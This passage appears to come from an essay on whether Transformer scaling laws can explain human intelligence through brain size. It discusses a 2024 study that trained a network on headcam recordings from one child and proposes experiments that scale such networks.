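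The scaling law makes it harder to explain human intelligence by brain size alone. If an ape's cortex improved with size as slowly as a Transformer's predictions do, tripling its size without adding to what the ape experiences in childhood would bring only a modest gain. But a different learning system could improve much faster with size, and nobody has measured how fast cortex improves. Chimpanzees and humans also have different childhoods, so brain size and the amount to learn may have increased together. Under the scaling law, performance improves most when both increase.

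Experiments that train networks on a child's own experience would be more relevant than those that use internet text. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a fairly ordinary network on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera that one child had worn at times between the ages of six months and two years. Shown four pictures and a word, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no inborn rules for learning words, so learning simple links between words and objects evidently does not require them. Researchers could enlarge such a network in steps on the same recordings, then change its learning rule while keeping its size fixed. If the larger networks began to combine words in new ways, that would support the size account in a way that results from internet text cannot.
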